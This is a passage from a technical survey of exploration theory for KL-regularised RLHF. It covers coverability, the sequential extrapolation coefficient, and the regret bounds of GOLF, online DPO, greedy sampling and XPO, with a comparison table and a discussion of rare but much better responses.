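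With K actions, C_cov is at most K. For 8.7 million well-separated caps, the policies that play the best action each put probability 1 on a different direction, so C_cov is 8.7 million. If Π instead contains the Gibbs policies with η = 5, choosing μ = π_ref shows that C_cov is at most 148 for any reward class.

For problems with H steps per episode, Xie and colleagues prove that the optimistic algorithm GOLF has ordinary regret of order H·√(C_cov·T·log|F|), up to logarithmic factors. The class F must satisfy *completeness*, meaning that if it contains a prediction of future reward from one step, it also contains the matching prediction from the step before.

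GOLF is optimistic about the expected total reward of an episode. In the earlier problem with a safe and a risky action, this is the average reward over contexts, so a cap that contexts rarely fall in adds little to the optimistic estimate. C_cov is at most 2 in that problem, and GOLF avoids the large losses of a learner that is optimistic about each context separately.

The proof treats each action as new until past policies have given it a total probability of at least C_cov·μ(a). Over all rounds, new actions contribute at most 2·C_cov to the regret. Once an action is no longer new, the ratio of its probability in the next round to the total probability it has already received is small, and for each action the sum of these ratios over T rounds grows only like log T.

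### The sequential extrapolation coefficient

Coverability depends only on the policies, and the eluder dimension only on the functions. Xie and colleagues introduced the *sequential extrapolation coefficient* (SEC) to cover both. In the form that Lee and colleagues use, it is the largest possible value of

Σₜ ( average of fₜ − gₜ under νₜ )² / ( λ + Σ_{s<t} average of (fₜ − gₜ)² under ν_s ),

where fₜ and gₜ are any functions in the class, each νₜ is a distribution over actions from an allowed set, and λ is a positive constant. Each term compares how much two functions disagree under the new distribution with how much they disagreed under the earlier ones.

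If each νₜ may be any single action, the SEC is closely related to the eluder dimension. For λ of at least 1 and T of at least dim(F, ε), Lee and colleagues prove that

ε²·dim(F, ε)/(λ + ε²) ≤ SEC ≤ constant · dim(F, 1/√T)·log T.

They describe the two quantities as equivalent up to constants and logarithms. That is accurate for a fixed scale, but the left side shrinks with ε². At ε = 0.01 and λ = 1, the left side is a ten-thousandth of the dimension, which is still 3 × 10¹² for the caps of height 0.01.

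If the distributions must instead come from a set with coverability C_cov, the argument for GOLF bounds the SEC by order C_cov·log T when function values lie between 0 and 1 and λ is at least 1. For Gibbs policies, this bound is at most of order e^η·log T. The SEC of the caps can therefore be huge when the learner may play any single direction, but moderate when it has to spread its choices as a Gibbs policy does.

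### Exploratory preference optimisation

Greedy sampling explores only as much as the Gibbs policy happens to. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show that this can fail badly when η is large. They study *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. This works because a Gibbs policy contains its own reward function:

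(1/η)·log( π\*(a)/π_ref(a) ) = R(a) − (1/η)·log Z.

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison.

The online version of DPO samples both replies from the current policy. Xie and colleagues give an example with only two actions, where the better action is very unlikely under π_ref. With constant probability, the learner does not try that action in the first ½·e^(η/8) rounds, and every policy it produces in those rounds has a J at least 1/8 below the best. For η = 100, that is about 134,000 rounds.

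A direct calculation shows that greedy sampling has the same weakness. Suppose action A has reward ½, action B has reward 0 or 1, and π_ref plays B with probability e^(−η/4). If the learner initially guesses that B has reward 0, it needs at least e^(η/4) rounds on average before it first plays B. If B has reward 1, the learner loses about ¼ in each of those rounds. A better proof could reduce the exponent in the greedy bound but not remove the exponential dependence on η.

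Their own algorithm, XPO, changes one line of online DPO. It samples one reply from the current policy and one from π_ref, and adds a term to the training objective that lowers the probability of the replies from π_ref. This term makes the policy optimistic, because it favours policies whose implied reward function promises a higher value. After T rounds, the best policy found falls short of the highest J by order

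(V + B)·e^(2B)·√(C_cov·log|Π|/T),

up to logarithms. B is again the range of rewards, and V limits the size of (1/η)·log(π/π_ref) over the policies in Π.

The bound grows exponentially with the reward range because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. The factor e^(2B) is about 7 for B = 1 and about 500 million for B = 10. The bound does not include the eluder dimension or an explicit exponential in η. In the two-action example, C_cov is at most 2, so XPO needs only a moderate number of rounds.

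For the caps, C_cov is about 148 at η = 5 but at least 13 million at η = 20. XPO's guarantee therefore does not avoid a large sample requirement once η is large enough for the caps to matter.

For a language model, an action is a whole reply, and C_cov concerns the probabilities of whole replies. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says eluder-type measures are sometimes too pessimistic for preference learning. It also notes that some coverability results depend on whole trajectories instead of single states. In general this can make C_cov much larger, but Xie and colleagues point out that it makes no difference for language models, because each state already includes all the text so far.

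They also report a preliminary experiment in which XPO uses much less preference data to match the performance of other versions of DPO. The theorem assumes that the learner minimises XPO's objective exactly. This objective is not convex in general, and they expect it to become harder to minimise as η grows.

| Method | Feedback | Eluder dimension in the bound | Exponential factor | Other coverage term |
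|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* | Rewards | No | None explicit | Coverage D of π_ref |
| K-UCB, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* | Rewards | Yes | None | None |
| Greedy, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Duels | Yes | e^(2η) for Bradley–Terry, e^(9η) in general | None |
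| Greedy, Wang and colleagues | Rewards or duels | No | e^(2η), or e^(3η) for general preferences | None |
| Greedy, Lee and colleagues | Duels, bilinear preferences | No | None in η | Feature coverage 1/C |
| XPO, Xie and colleagues | Duels, Bradley–Terry | No | e^(2B) | C_cov |

### Much better but rare responses

An algorithm can have low regularised regret and still miss responses that are far better than anything π_ref usually produces. Finding such responses is a main reason to explore. Xie and colleagues hope that feedback could push a language model beyond human abilities, for instance in writing proofs, because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. They add that a model is unlikely to produce new, correct proofs by chance.

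A larger η brings rare responses back into the objective but weakens the guarantees. For any policy π, the learner's shortfall against π in plain reward is at most its regularised regret plus KL(π, π_ref)/η per round. By this calculation, coming within 0.1 of a policy that stays inside the cap requires η = 165, which makes e^(2η) about 10¹⁴³. Lee and colleagues prove that no choice of η turns the 2025 greedy bound into an ordinary regret bound of order T^c with c < 1. Letting η grow in proportion to log T gives a bound of order T/log T at best.

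For the caps, a practical learner could not find these responses anyway, since every algorithm needs millions of rounds to find one. The limitation is also milder when π_ref is a capable language model. If the model gives an excellent response once in a thousand samples, log(1/q) is only 6.9, so with an extra reward of 1, an η of about 7 is enough for that response to matter.

But some actions that are rare under the reference policy are easy to find. For the earlier neuron without a bias, in 20 dimensions and with a uniform reference, 40 noiseless observations are enough to find the best direction, which earns 1 per round. Yet the best regularised policy at η = 5 earns only about 0.22 on average. Earning 0.9 requires η of about 90, where e^(2η) is about 10⁷⁸ and even C_cov is about 8 × 10¹⁰.
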